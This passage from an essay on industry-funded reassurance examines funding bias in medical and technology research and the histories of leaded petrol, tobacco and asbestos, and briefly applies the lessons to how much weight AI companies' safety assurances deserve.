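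Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year, and whether it was peer reviewed. None of these predicted the conclusion, but a tie to the industry multiplied the odds of concluding "not harmful" by about 88. Because there were so few articles, the true multiple could be anywhere from 16 to several hundred, though even 16 would be very large.

Peer review is a weak defence against conflicts of interest in research. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, point out that a reviewer can't tell when a company has chosen data because they understate the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. A study using those data may contain no mistakes for the reviewer to find.

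Medical trials give authors less freedom, and the effect there is much smaller. Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with other studies. In its 2017 update, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues drew on 75 papers:

| Measure | Industry-funded compared with other studies |
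|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as often |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often |

Sponsorship is associated with more favourable results and with conclusions that match those results less closely. Readers who rely on a study's data tables rather than its conclusions can avoid some of the bias, but not the bias in the data itself.

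Lundh and colleagues found much weaker evidence on safety. Industry-funded studies reported favourable results on harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but this estimate came from only four papers and had a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93. The best evidence on sponsorship therefore concerns whether products work, and may not carry over to whether they are dangerous.

### How funding shapes a body of research

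Sponsored trials were no worse than others on most usual measures of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. This suggests that something other than sloppy methods explains the difference.

A company can make its new drug look better by comparing it with a placebo, or with too low a dose of a rival drug, instead of the best existing treatment at the right dose. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe similar choices at technology companies. Researchers often study the harms of social media by asking people to give it up for a few weeks. Such studies can understate the harm, because harms that build up over years may not reverse that quickly, and people who quit may still be affected by the people around them who use it.

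The standard of proof can also shift. Researchers often count a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted 10% in a study of its platform's benefits to well-being. Studies of possible harms to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 1.5% of the time, but after the correction it was no longer statistically significant. The correction is good practice, and the complaint is that the study of benefits used a looser test.

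A company can also publish its favourable studies and withhold the rest. Or it may fund research into other causes of the harm. Coca-Cola funded research on obesity and lack of exercise, and the tobacco industry promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, which made the research a better distraction from smoking.

Finally, a sponsor can shift a field's conclusions by funding researchers whose methods already favour its product. Suppose 100 teams study a product, and 50 use methods that usually detect its harm while 50 use methods that usually miss it. If a company gives the second 50 enough money to double their output, about two thirds of the papers will report no harm, even though every team is honest and none has changed its methods. Philosophers of science call this *industrial selection*. The effect grows as the funded researchers win promotion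 and train students.

Some of the gap between company-funded and other medical trials would exist even if every sponsor were scrupulous, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. The passive-smoking reviews are harder to explain that way, since the reviewers had much the same question and could read the same studies, but the industry may have hired people who already doubted the danger. Experiments that randomly assigned people to roles in lawsuits or company sales avoid this problem, though they involved small sums and roles held only briefly. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that interests distort judgement, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

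### Ties in technology research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% of the papers had an author who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period for which the journal requires disclosure. Only 20% of the papers mentioned any such tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

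Half the papers had a tie, but only 21% of the 1,210 authors did, because a paper counts if any of its authors has a tie, and authors with ties publish a lot. The researchers also checked editors, and used the few reviewers whose names were public to estimate ties among the rest. They concluded that only about one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This figure is less reliable than the others because it extrapolates from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

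A tie to a company is much weaker evidence of bias than a distorted result. The most common tie was having written a paper with a company's employee, which counted even if the new paper was about a rival's platform. The study didn't test whether researchers with ties reached findings more favourable to companies on the same question, but it did find that they worked on different questions. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. We would expect this pattern if companies steered attention towards users, but also if they had more to offer people who already studied users.

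The researchers themselves might struggle to pass a stricter version of their test. They disclose that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and that a research centre to which two of them belong has taken money from Microsoft. In a small field, it is hard to find experts who have never dealt with the companies.

Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, measured conflicts in research on language processing, the field behind chatbots, by counting papers with at least one author from industry. More than a quarter of papers had one overall, and more than a third did by 2024. The count shows how many papers warrant a question about interests, but not whether those interests affected the research. An employee's name on a paper does at least make the interest plain.

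### Who sees less risk

People's position in society is correlated with how much danger they see, even when nobody is paying them. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, analysed a survey of 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards. On average, white men rated the risks lower than white women and non-white people of either sex did. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who saw very little risk in anything. They tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative than other people, and to trust experts and authorities more.

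Melissa Finucane and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a later national survey, published in 2000 as *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk*. Non-white men didn't share white men's low ratings, so biological sex is a poor explanation. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk because they do more to create and control hazardous technologies, and benefit more from them. That would make the pattern a mild form of insulation, but political outlook could also explain much of it. A survey of opinions also can't show who is right, and on some hazards the people who saw little risk may have been closest to the truth.

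People who work closely on a technology can have more doubts about it than people one step removed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance and found a pattern he called the "certainty trough". The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how they had got them, and had doubts. Those who were committed to the programme but took the figures from others had the fewest doubts, while outsiders who opposed it had many. If AI companies are similar, a chief executive or an investor may sound surer than the staff who run the tests, and a listener would do better to ask the staff. However, the idea comes from interviews about one technology, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI.

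*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Of all the researchers surveyed, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey.

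These figures fit the idea that people who gain from a technology worry less about it, although the people in companies were more worried than the others about some things, including hype and lost jobs. The survey provides little evidence about MacKenzie's trough, because it went to people who had published research papers and not to the managers and investors one step away from the research. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views.

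### How large a discount

Passive smoking is now known to be harmful, so the reviews of it can be used to calculate roughly how much a reviewer's reassurance would change a listener's estimate of the risk. Reviewers with industry ties said "not harmful" 94% of the time. If they would always have said this about a harmless substance, their likelihood ratio is 0.94, and a listener who started at even odds would still put the probability of harm at 48%. The other reviewers said "not harmful" 13% of the time. If they would have said this about a harmless substance 90% of the time, their ratio is 0.13 divided by 0.90, or 0.14, and the same listener would put the probability of harm at 13%.

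For medical trials the calculation needs more assumptions. Suppose that half of all treatments work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't, and so for half of all treatments. Sponsored trials would be favourable 1.27 times as often if they favoured 90% of the treatments that work and 37% of those that don't (a ratio of 0.41). The chance that a treatment is useless would then fall from 50% to 20% after a favourable independent trial, and to 29% after a favourable sponsored one. The sponsored trial is weaker evidence, but still well worth reading.

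The evidence supports anything from a moderate discount to ignoring the reassurance almost completely. Support for a moderate discount comes from studies that followed fixed procedures and counted patients, and whose data regulators can demand. Support for ignoring it almost completely comes from review articles in which experts gave their overall judgement of a disputed danger while an industry was fighting regulation. A forecast that AI won't cause a catastrophe looks more like the review articles, because so much of it is judgement.

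Neither figure applies directly to AI risk, however. Barnes and Bero's numbers are useful because we know that passive smoking is harmful. Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so we can't count how often the reassurers were wrong. Lundh and colleagues had thousands of independent studies for comparison, whereas independent experts on the most advanced AI can't examine much of what the companies know. And a tobacco company's consultants could expect to escape most of the harm from other people's smoke, but an AI executive who worries about extinction can't expect to escape it.

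A listener can still try both figures to see whether the choice between them matters. The cautious listener from earlier started at 10% and would accept a risk of at most 5%. A reassurance as informative as the sponsored trials would lower their estimate of the risk to 4.4%, so they could go ahead. If the reassurance were only as informative as the tobacco reviews, their estimate would be 9.5%, and they should refuse.

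## What the makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and asbestos said and knew

History lets us study how self-interest affects judgement over longer periods than any experiment, and with far more at stake. For decades the makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and asbestos told people that these products were safe, or safe enough. All three did enormous harm. Lawsuits and archives have since made many of the companies' letters and contracts public, so we can compare what the companies said with what they knew, and ask who bore the harm, who controlled the evidence and what ended the reassurance. Because these cases are famous for false reassurance, we can't use them to estimate how often reassurance is false, but they show in detail how it can go wrong.

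### Lead: warnings before the first sale

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", the uneven burning that limited their power. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

Doctors had long known that lead was a poison, and warnings about leaded petrol came before it was first sold. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz describe a letter that the chemist William Mansfield Clark sent to the US Public Health Service in October 1922. Clark feared that lead dust would hang low over busy streets and called the additive "a serious menace to the public health". The official whose division would have run tests on it advised against them, saying that they might take a year and that ordinary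 use would show whether there was a risk.

The Surgeon General then asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had given it "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect, and sales began in February 1923.

In late October 1924, workers who made the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill out of 49 workers. Kovarik counts seven deaths there and at least twelve more at DuPont and General Motors plants. A supervisor at Bayway said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard".

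On 30 October, Midgley met reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters in New York. He poured the liquid over his hands, dried them on a handkerchief and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. "I'm not taking any chance whatever," he said, and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. About a year earlier, according to Rosner and Markowitz, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

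Midgley put his own health at considerable risk. But his demonstration tested whether a minute's contact would make a man collapse, while Clark's letter was about small amounts of dust that people would breathe for years. Midgley would have walked away from the press conference whether or not exhaust fumes were dangerous, so his survival was almost no evidence about the risk to the public (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The reporters would have learned more from hearing about his own illness, and they did learn more by questioning him. He admitted that two men had died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and that doctors were watching more than 50 others.

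### A government study with a company veto

General Motors expected people to distrust a study of its own, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 the company gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, asked for the right of "approval" too, and the Bureau agreed. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters, in case a newspaper got hold of one.

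The Bureau published its preliminary findings the day after Midgley's press conference and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and hadn't let dust accumulate as it would in a garage. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had already turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors because the terms gave him too little freedom. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning at work, warned the Surgeon General that people would always doubt a reassuring result the company had paid for.

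A veto over publication weakens a single favourable finding surprisingly little. If the Bureau had found danger and the company had blocked publication, the public would have heard nothing, so hearing "no danger" is still informative. The veto is a bigger problem when nothing is published, because outsiders could not have told a suppressed study from an unfinished one. It also gives researchers a reason to choose methods and wording that the sponsor will approve. The ventilated cages were therefore a more serious objection than the contract, and critics could raise it without having seen the contract.

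### Kehoe's offer and Touart's reply

The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, after Ethyl had suspended sales. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records him telling the audience that no federal law would let his service control the additive even if it proved harmful.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, made the industry's most important argument. He said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but that they should not discard something so useful "on the basis of opinions". Later writers call this position, that use should continue until critics prove actual harm, the *Kehoe rule*.

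M. de M. Touart, who ran a New York hospital that had treated men suspected of having tetraethyl lead poisoning, wanted leaded petrol kept off the market until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Some of his patients were excreting lead but had no symptoms that a doctor could find, so he suspected that many more people were being poisoned without knowing it. Joseph Aub of Harvard, who calculated that adding lead to all the country's petrol would scatter about 50,000 tons of it a year, also wanted proof of safety first.

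David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought the day's evidence had clearly established a hazard but not its size. He said the only way to measure it was to observe large numbers of people in places where the fuel was in general use. Strictly applied, Touart's proposal would have ruled out that experiment, while under Kehoe's everyone would have been a subject. As a compromise, Haven Emerson of Columbia suggested that while sales were suspended, researchers could recreate the conditions of a garage and examine the people who worked there.

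Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, argued that 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings if there were going to be any. The absence of reported cases was weak evidence of safety, because slow poisoning is hard to notice. Suppose a dangerous fuel had only a 10% chance of causing recognisable cases in that time. Seeing none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so a listener who began at even odds would still put the probability of danger at 47%. Edsall had told the conference that people who absorb lead develop anaemia or vague ill health far more often than the well-known symptoms. He called reports that nobody had been sick "negligible" as testimony.

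The attendance list places Kehoe at a medical college in Cincinnati, Hayhurst with the state of Ohio and Frederick Flinn, another researcher, at Columbia University, but all three worked for Ethyl. Kehoe made his connection plain by speaking of the industry's attitude as "our attitude", but Hayhurst was advising the company and its critics at the same time. Both Hayhurst and Flinn were less confident in private. Flinn wrote to a government colleague that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked him to keep the remark confidential.

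### Why either outcome suited the company

After the conference, a committee of leading medical scientists examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, as long as suitable regulations controlled its sale and use. The committee also said that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease in susceptible people. It urged the government to keep investigating and to ask Congress for funding.

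The government never did so. Kehoe explained that because there was no sign of immediate danger, it seemed better for the industry to pay for further studies.

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Alan Loeb's analysis of the Kehoe rule from the 1990s. Loeb noticed that Ethyl would do well under the rule whether or not lead was harmful. The company would have been right to keep selling it if it turned out to be harmless, and if it turned out to be harmful, sales would continue for the years it took to prove this, while the public bore the harm.

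Suppose a company earns 10 a year from a product whose harm costs the public 100 a year, and sincerely promises to stop selling the product on the day somebody proves the harm. If the proof takes 5 years, the company gains 50 and the public loses 500. If it takes 40 years, the company gains 400 and the public loses 4,000. The promise costs the company nothing until the proof arrives, and each year of delay earns it another 10. Anyone who hears such a promise should therefore ask who will look for the proof and who will pay them.

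Nriagu is guessing at Kehoe's state of mind when he writes that Kehoe knew his assurance "carried no weight". Kehoe told the conference that his own results were not "conclusive in any way" and needed more work, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if he were being cynical. The rule would have suited Ethyl just as well if Kehoe was sincere.

### One laboratory for forty years

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, funded most of his research and paid his salary, apart from a dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director. He described the laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead, and said its conclusions influenced health officials in America and abroad.

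Kehoe's central idea can be traced to a result he presented in 1925. He had tested men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded petrol, and found lead in their urine and stools as well. Edsall concluded that the tests must have gone wrong. Howard Haggard of Yale thought the men had absorbed lead from petrol after all. Kehoe later developed a third explanation, that some lead in the body is natural, people excrete it about as fast as they take it in, and it does no harm below a certain level.

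The geochemist Clair Patterson undermined this explanation while trying to work out the age of the Earth. He was measuring lead in meteorites, and found that lead from the modern world contaminated everything in his laboratory, including his own hair. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If he was right, the people whom Kehoe called normal had amounts of lead in their bodies that were typical for the time but well above natural levels.

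Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant", but advised the journal to print the paper so that other scientists could demolish it. This is evidence that Kehoe was sincere, and it suggests that a researcher can slow a field's progress for decades without hiding anything, if nobody else has the money to check the work. Patterson lost research funding after the paper was published, and Kovarik reports that oil-industry members of his university's board pressed for his dismissal.

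Ending the use of leaded petrol took new legal authority and a change in carmakers' interests, as well as new evidence. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the authority that the Surgeon General had lacked, and the agency decided that it could act without irrefutable proof of harm. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The EPA issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, after a court gave it 30 days to decide.

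Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson drafted that rule, and describe the opposition to it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). One lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job. The industry warned that up to 50 refineries might close, but by their account only one small, old refinery did, purportedly because of the rules. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98%. Bridbord and Hanson have reason to be proud of the rule, and children also took in lead from paint, but a fall that large is hard to explain without the change in petrol. No filling station in the world still sells leaded petrol for cars, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

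The people who had reassured the public breathed the same air as everyone else, and so did their children. Their own exposure protected nobody, because they didn't think the air was dangerous.

Historians disagree about whether the companies knew of a substitute for lead. The industry said in 1925 that it had none, and many later writers accepted this. Kovarik argues that this was false and that General Motors knew it, because Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. The conference record supports Kovarik, at least in part. Frank Howard, who called leaded petrol an "apparent gift of God", said there that benzene blends had made up 70% of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923. But he mentioned them because benzene is also a cumulative poison. It is easier to show that alternatives existed than that a safe one could have supplied the whole country at a similar price.

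### Cigarettes and the call for more research

In 1939 two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer, and a major study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* supported the link in 1950. Tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research into tobacco and health, and announced a new committee to oversee it.

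*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the thinking behind the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. John Hill, the head of a public relations company, persuaded tobacco executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They could keep a controversy going by paying for the work of scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease.

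A call for more research is a clever way to reassure people because more research is nearly always needed, and a company that pays for it looks responsible. The call implies that people can carry on as usual while they wait, which in this case meant continuing to smoke. Someone who honestly wanted more evidence would say what result would change their mind and roughly when to expect it. The Frank Statement named no result that would lead the companies to warn their customers. In 1999, 35 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies still maintained that its dangers were unproven.

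Cigarette companies could keep people smoking by making them less sure that cigarettes were harmful, without convincing them that cigarettes were safe. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes and finds it painful to give them up might stop only if the chance of serious harm seemed to be above 50%. If published studies had raised that person's estimate to 80%, an advertisement that lowered it to 45% would be enough to keep them smoking, even though they would still think cigarettes were quite likely to hurt them. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

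Internal documents made public by leaks and lawsuits, summarised in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), show that the tobacco industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine was addictive, and hid both facts. The industry also tried to influence how scientific opinion appeared. At a 1987 conference on smoking and health in Japan, Japan Tobacco had about 40 scientists present "neutral" papers to change the tone of the meeting. Anyone in the audience who counted the experts on each side would have included scientists the company had sent.

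Governments sometimes accepted voluntary agreements, such as marketing codes, in place of laws. Gilmore and colleagues cite a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based tobacco company, which showed that tobacco companies knew these agreements didn't work. The companies promoted them anyway to head off effective regulation and gain credibility with officials.

A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the tobacco industry's research bodies. In 2006, in a civil racketeering case brought by the US government, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke. She also banned them from re-creating the research bodies in another form. Her finding is stronger evidence than a historian's interpretation because the companies had lawyers in court to challenge and explain the documents.

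Nriagu sees a big difference between cigarettes and leaded petrol, because smokers choose to smoke while nobody chooses to breathe exhaust fumes. The distinction has some merit, but the tobacco companies had distorted the information smokers relied on when choosing, and many smokers found that they couldn't stop.

### Asbestos: a known disease and a hidden cancer

Asbestos is a mineral whose fibres resist heat, and manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, roofing and car brakes. Doctors knew early that its dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) dates the first description of lung damage on X-rays to 1918 and a large study of British textile workers to 1930. In a 1935 American study, 87% of workers with more than 15 years in the industry had abnormal X-rays. By then some insurers had been refusing to cover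 asbestos workers for years.

Although the industry couldn't hide the disease from doctors, it could still tell its workers little about it. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked whether the magazine could publish something about asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the rival firm Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown agreed.

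The following year, several companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they could decide what to publish. In 1943 its director, LeRoy Gardner, found lung tumours in most of a group of mice that had breathed asbestos. Fletcher gives the rate as 81.8% in *The Saranac Coverup*, a podcast made for a law firm that represents asbestos victims. The laboratory's own records would be a more reliable source for the exact figure. Gardner died in 1946, and when his successors published the experiments in 1951, they left out the tumours, as the companies had wanted.

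Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, found that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed evidence that asbestos caused cancer, which delayed warnings to the people who worked with it.

The suppression didn't hide the link between asbestos and cancer from everybody. The American Medical Association's journal listed asbestos among known or suspected causes of cancer at work in 1944, and by 1952 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* said that asbestos dust caused cancer. A company lawyer could fairly say that the link was no secret, but a worker lagging pipes in a shipyard didn't read medical journals, and the mouse results would have been strong evidence when doctors had mainly scattered case reports.

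Public bodies also gave false reassurance, without any conspiracy. In 1938 the US Public Health Service suggested a limit of five million dust particles per cubic foot of air. Only 12% of the workers it studied had been in the job for more than ten years, and three workers had developed asbestosis at levels below the proposed limit. The Service called the figure tentative, but others left out that word, and the limit stayed in use for about thirty years. A wartime study of shipyards concluded that covering pipes with asbestos was a safe occupation below that limit, although most of the men had done it for less than five years and asbestosis usually takes longer to appear.

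The physician Irving Selikoff obtained much better evidence in 1964 by working with a union instead of a company. The union's records let him follow 632 insulation workers over many years. Lung cancer had killed 45 of them, compared with the 6.6 expected from ordinary death rates. Another twelve had died of asbestosis and four of mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. At a conference of the New York Academy of Sciences, industry representatives agreed, against their own interest, that the only way to prevent these cancers was to stop using asbestos. American industry still went on to use more than 700,000 tons of it a year.

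### "Safer" and "safe"

The asbestos industry later defended *chrysotile*, or white asbestos, which makes up about 95% of all asbestos ever used. Its producers say that other kinds caused most of the cancers and that workers can handle chrysotile safely under controlled conditions.

The claim that chrysotile is much less dangerous than other asbestos may be partly true. The lawyer who runs the website Schachtman Law argues that crocidolite, or blue asbestos, is much more dangerous, and that treating all kinds alike kept it in use for too long. Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, dispute the evidence for a large difference, though they acknowledge that some people regard the question as legitimate and unsettled. But even a large difference wouldn't make chrysotile safe. If one material killed 100 in every 1,000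 workers and another killed 10, most people would still refuse to work with the second, even though it is ten times safer.

The evidence for controlled use is poor. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010) cites 15 reports by a public health institute in Quebec, then a centre of chrysotile mining. All 15 found that Quebec had failed to achieve controlled use. Countries with fewer inspectors are unlikely to do better.

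Companies facing lawsuits also paid for new research. Mechanics were suing General Motors, Ford and Chrysler over asbestos in brakes, and between 2001 and 2008 the three companies spent almost $37 million on consultants who published papers and testified in court. The building-materials company Georgia-Pacific funded a series of articles that its own lawyer reviewed before publication. None of the articles mentioned the lawyer, and two falsely said that the company had taken no part in designing the study, analysing the data or preparing the manuscript. Someone who later counts the published papers may find an apparent consensus that one side paid for.

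Asbestos law still differs from country to country in 2026. By 2010, 52 countries had banned all forms of asbestos. The United States had no general ban until March 2024, when the EPA prohibited the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos but gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to replace it. The Rotterdam Convention requires that countries be told about the dangers of listed chemicals before importing them, but its members must agree unanimously to list a chemical. In 2008 a handful of countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, blocked the listing of chrysotile against the wishes of more than a hundred others.

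### Two unsigned editorials

In March 2026 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, retracted an unsigned commentary from 1977 that said there was no reason to believe that normal use of cosmetic talc had caused cancer. Cosmetic talc can contain asbestos, and American officials were then considering whether to require companies to test for it. Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*, explains that he and Gerald Markowitz had given the journal evidence that the author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, which made talcum powder. According to Columbia Public Health, the author had also shown the company a draft and changed it in response to its comments.

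Rosner and Markowitz had uncovered a very similar case forty years earlier. In the 1920s the *American Journal of Public Health* printed an unsigned editorial reporting the "complete safety" of leaded petrol as far as public health was concerned. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and was secretly a consultant to Ethyl. Readers took both pieces for the considered view of a medical journal. Readers who don't know who is speaking can't use most of the usual ways of judging a speaker, such as their interests, credentials and track record.

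Johnson & Johnson replied that the two historians are themselves paid experts for people suing over talc (Insurance Journal, 2026). Rosner says openly that he testifies for plaintiffs. This is a good reason for caution about the historians' opinions, but it hardly affects the finding about the consultant, which rests on documents that the journal could examine. Rosner goes beyond those documents when he says that hundreds of court cases over ovarian cancer have proved the commentary wrong. A lawsuit shows only that someone alleges harm, and *The Lancet* withdrew the piece because of the author's undeclared interest. It is also unclear how much the commentary mattered. Retraction Watch's *The Lancet retracts half-century-old unsigned commentary on talc for undisclosed industry ties* quotes a lawyer who defends companies as saying that nobody would rely on the commentary "to any significant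 degree".

### Error, control and concealment

Lying by companies played a much larger part in some of these histories than in others. The officials who set the 1938 limit on asbestos dust seem to have made an honest mistake by studying workers for less time than the disease takes to develop. They needed older workers to examine, and someone assigned to recheck the limit ten years later.

Kehoe's research on lead is harder to classify. He published his results, defended them in public and apparently believed them. But a single industry paid for nearly all the research in the field, so his errors went uncorrected for as long as that funding lasted. Requiring him to disclose his funding wouldn't have helped much, because it was fairly well known. A second laboratory with public money might have found the flaw in his comparison group in the 1930s, since two scientists had already suggested in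 1925 that something was wrong with it.

The tobacco companies, and the asbestos companies that paid for the Saranac experiments, had evidence of harm and kept it from the people at risk. Others could uncover that evidence, though with tobacco it took leaks and lawsuits.

All three failures can occur in one industry. Asbestos had a mistaken safety limit, a sponsor with control over publication, and executives who preferred silence. Proof that the officials were honest would not have shown whether the executives were.

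### What a listener could have noticed

The public couldn't have known at the time about much of the most damning evidence, including the Bureau of Mines contract, Hayhurst's consultancy, the letters between Simpson and Brown, and the tumours in the mice. But several other signs were public, and somebody pointed out each one.

To reassure people, the makers often answered an easier question than the one they had been asked, as Midgley did by washing his hands in front of the reporters. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Midgley's demonstration had no bearing on that prediction.

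The studies were also too short to show the harm in question. The drivers in the 1926 report had used leaded petrol for about two years, and the report warned that this might not be long enough. People who repeated its conclusion tended to leave out that warning, as happened with the word "tentative" in the case of asbestos. A listener who went back to the original report would have found it less reassuring than the people who quoted it.

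People could often see who was paying for the research and what they got for their money. *Winning the Battle but Losing the War* (1974), a magazine article on half a century of asbestos research, described the industry's scientific strategy as minimising the problem and shifting the blame, and compared it with the tobacco companies' strategy. The article appeared more than twenty years before courts and historians had read most of the tobacco industry's files.

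These signs can show that a reassurance has little evidence behind it, but none of them proves that the product is dangerous. Companies also pay for most of the research on harmless products, and a short study may be all that anyone has had time to do. A listener who hears such a reassurance should stay close to the estimate of the risk they started with. For lead, that estimate was already worrying, because doctors had been describing the metal's effects for centuries.

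The 1926 committee called its conclusion provisional, named the study that should come next and asked for public money to pay for it. The most useful check was to ask whether that study had been done, which took no expertise. By 1930 any journalist could have asked the Surgeon General's office and learned that the government had never begun it.

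## False alarms and reassurances that turned out right

A defender of industry can object that people remember leaded petrol, cigarettes and asbestos because the reassurances about them were wrong, while hardly anyone writes the history of a company that correctly said its product was harmless.

Some invented counts show how much this selection matters. Suppose people have questioned the safety of 1,000 products, and each maker has responded.

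| | Maker said "safe" | Maker gave a warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless products | 945 | 5 | 950 |
| Harmful products | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| All products | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The makers gave false reassurance about 45 of the 50 harmful products, yet more than 95% of all their reassurances were true. A historian who studies only the harmful products will learn that makers call 90% of them safe. Someone who has just been told that a new product is safe needs to know what share of such statements are false. That share is 4.5% here, and calculating it requires counting the harmless products too.

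The makers in this example don't deserve much credit for being right so often, because most of the products were harmless. Their reassurance only lowered the estimated chance of harm from 5% to 4.5%.

The European Environment Agency was open about this kind of selection in its 2001 collection of case histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*. Each case concerned something governments had regarded as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable.

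### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the agency's second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for the missing cases. For their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a handful of books.

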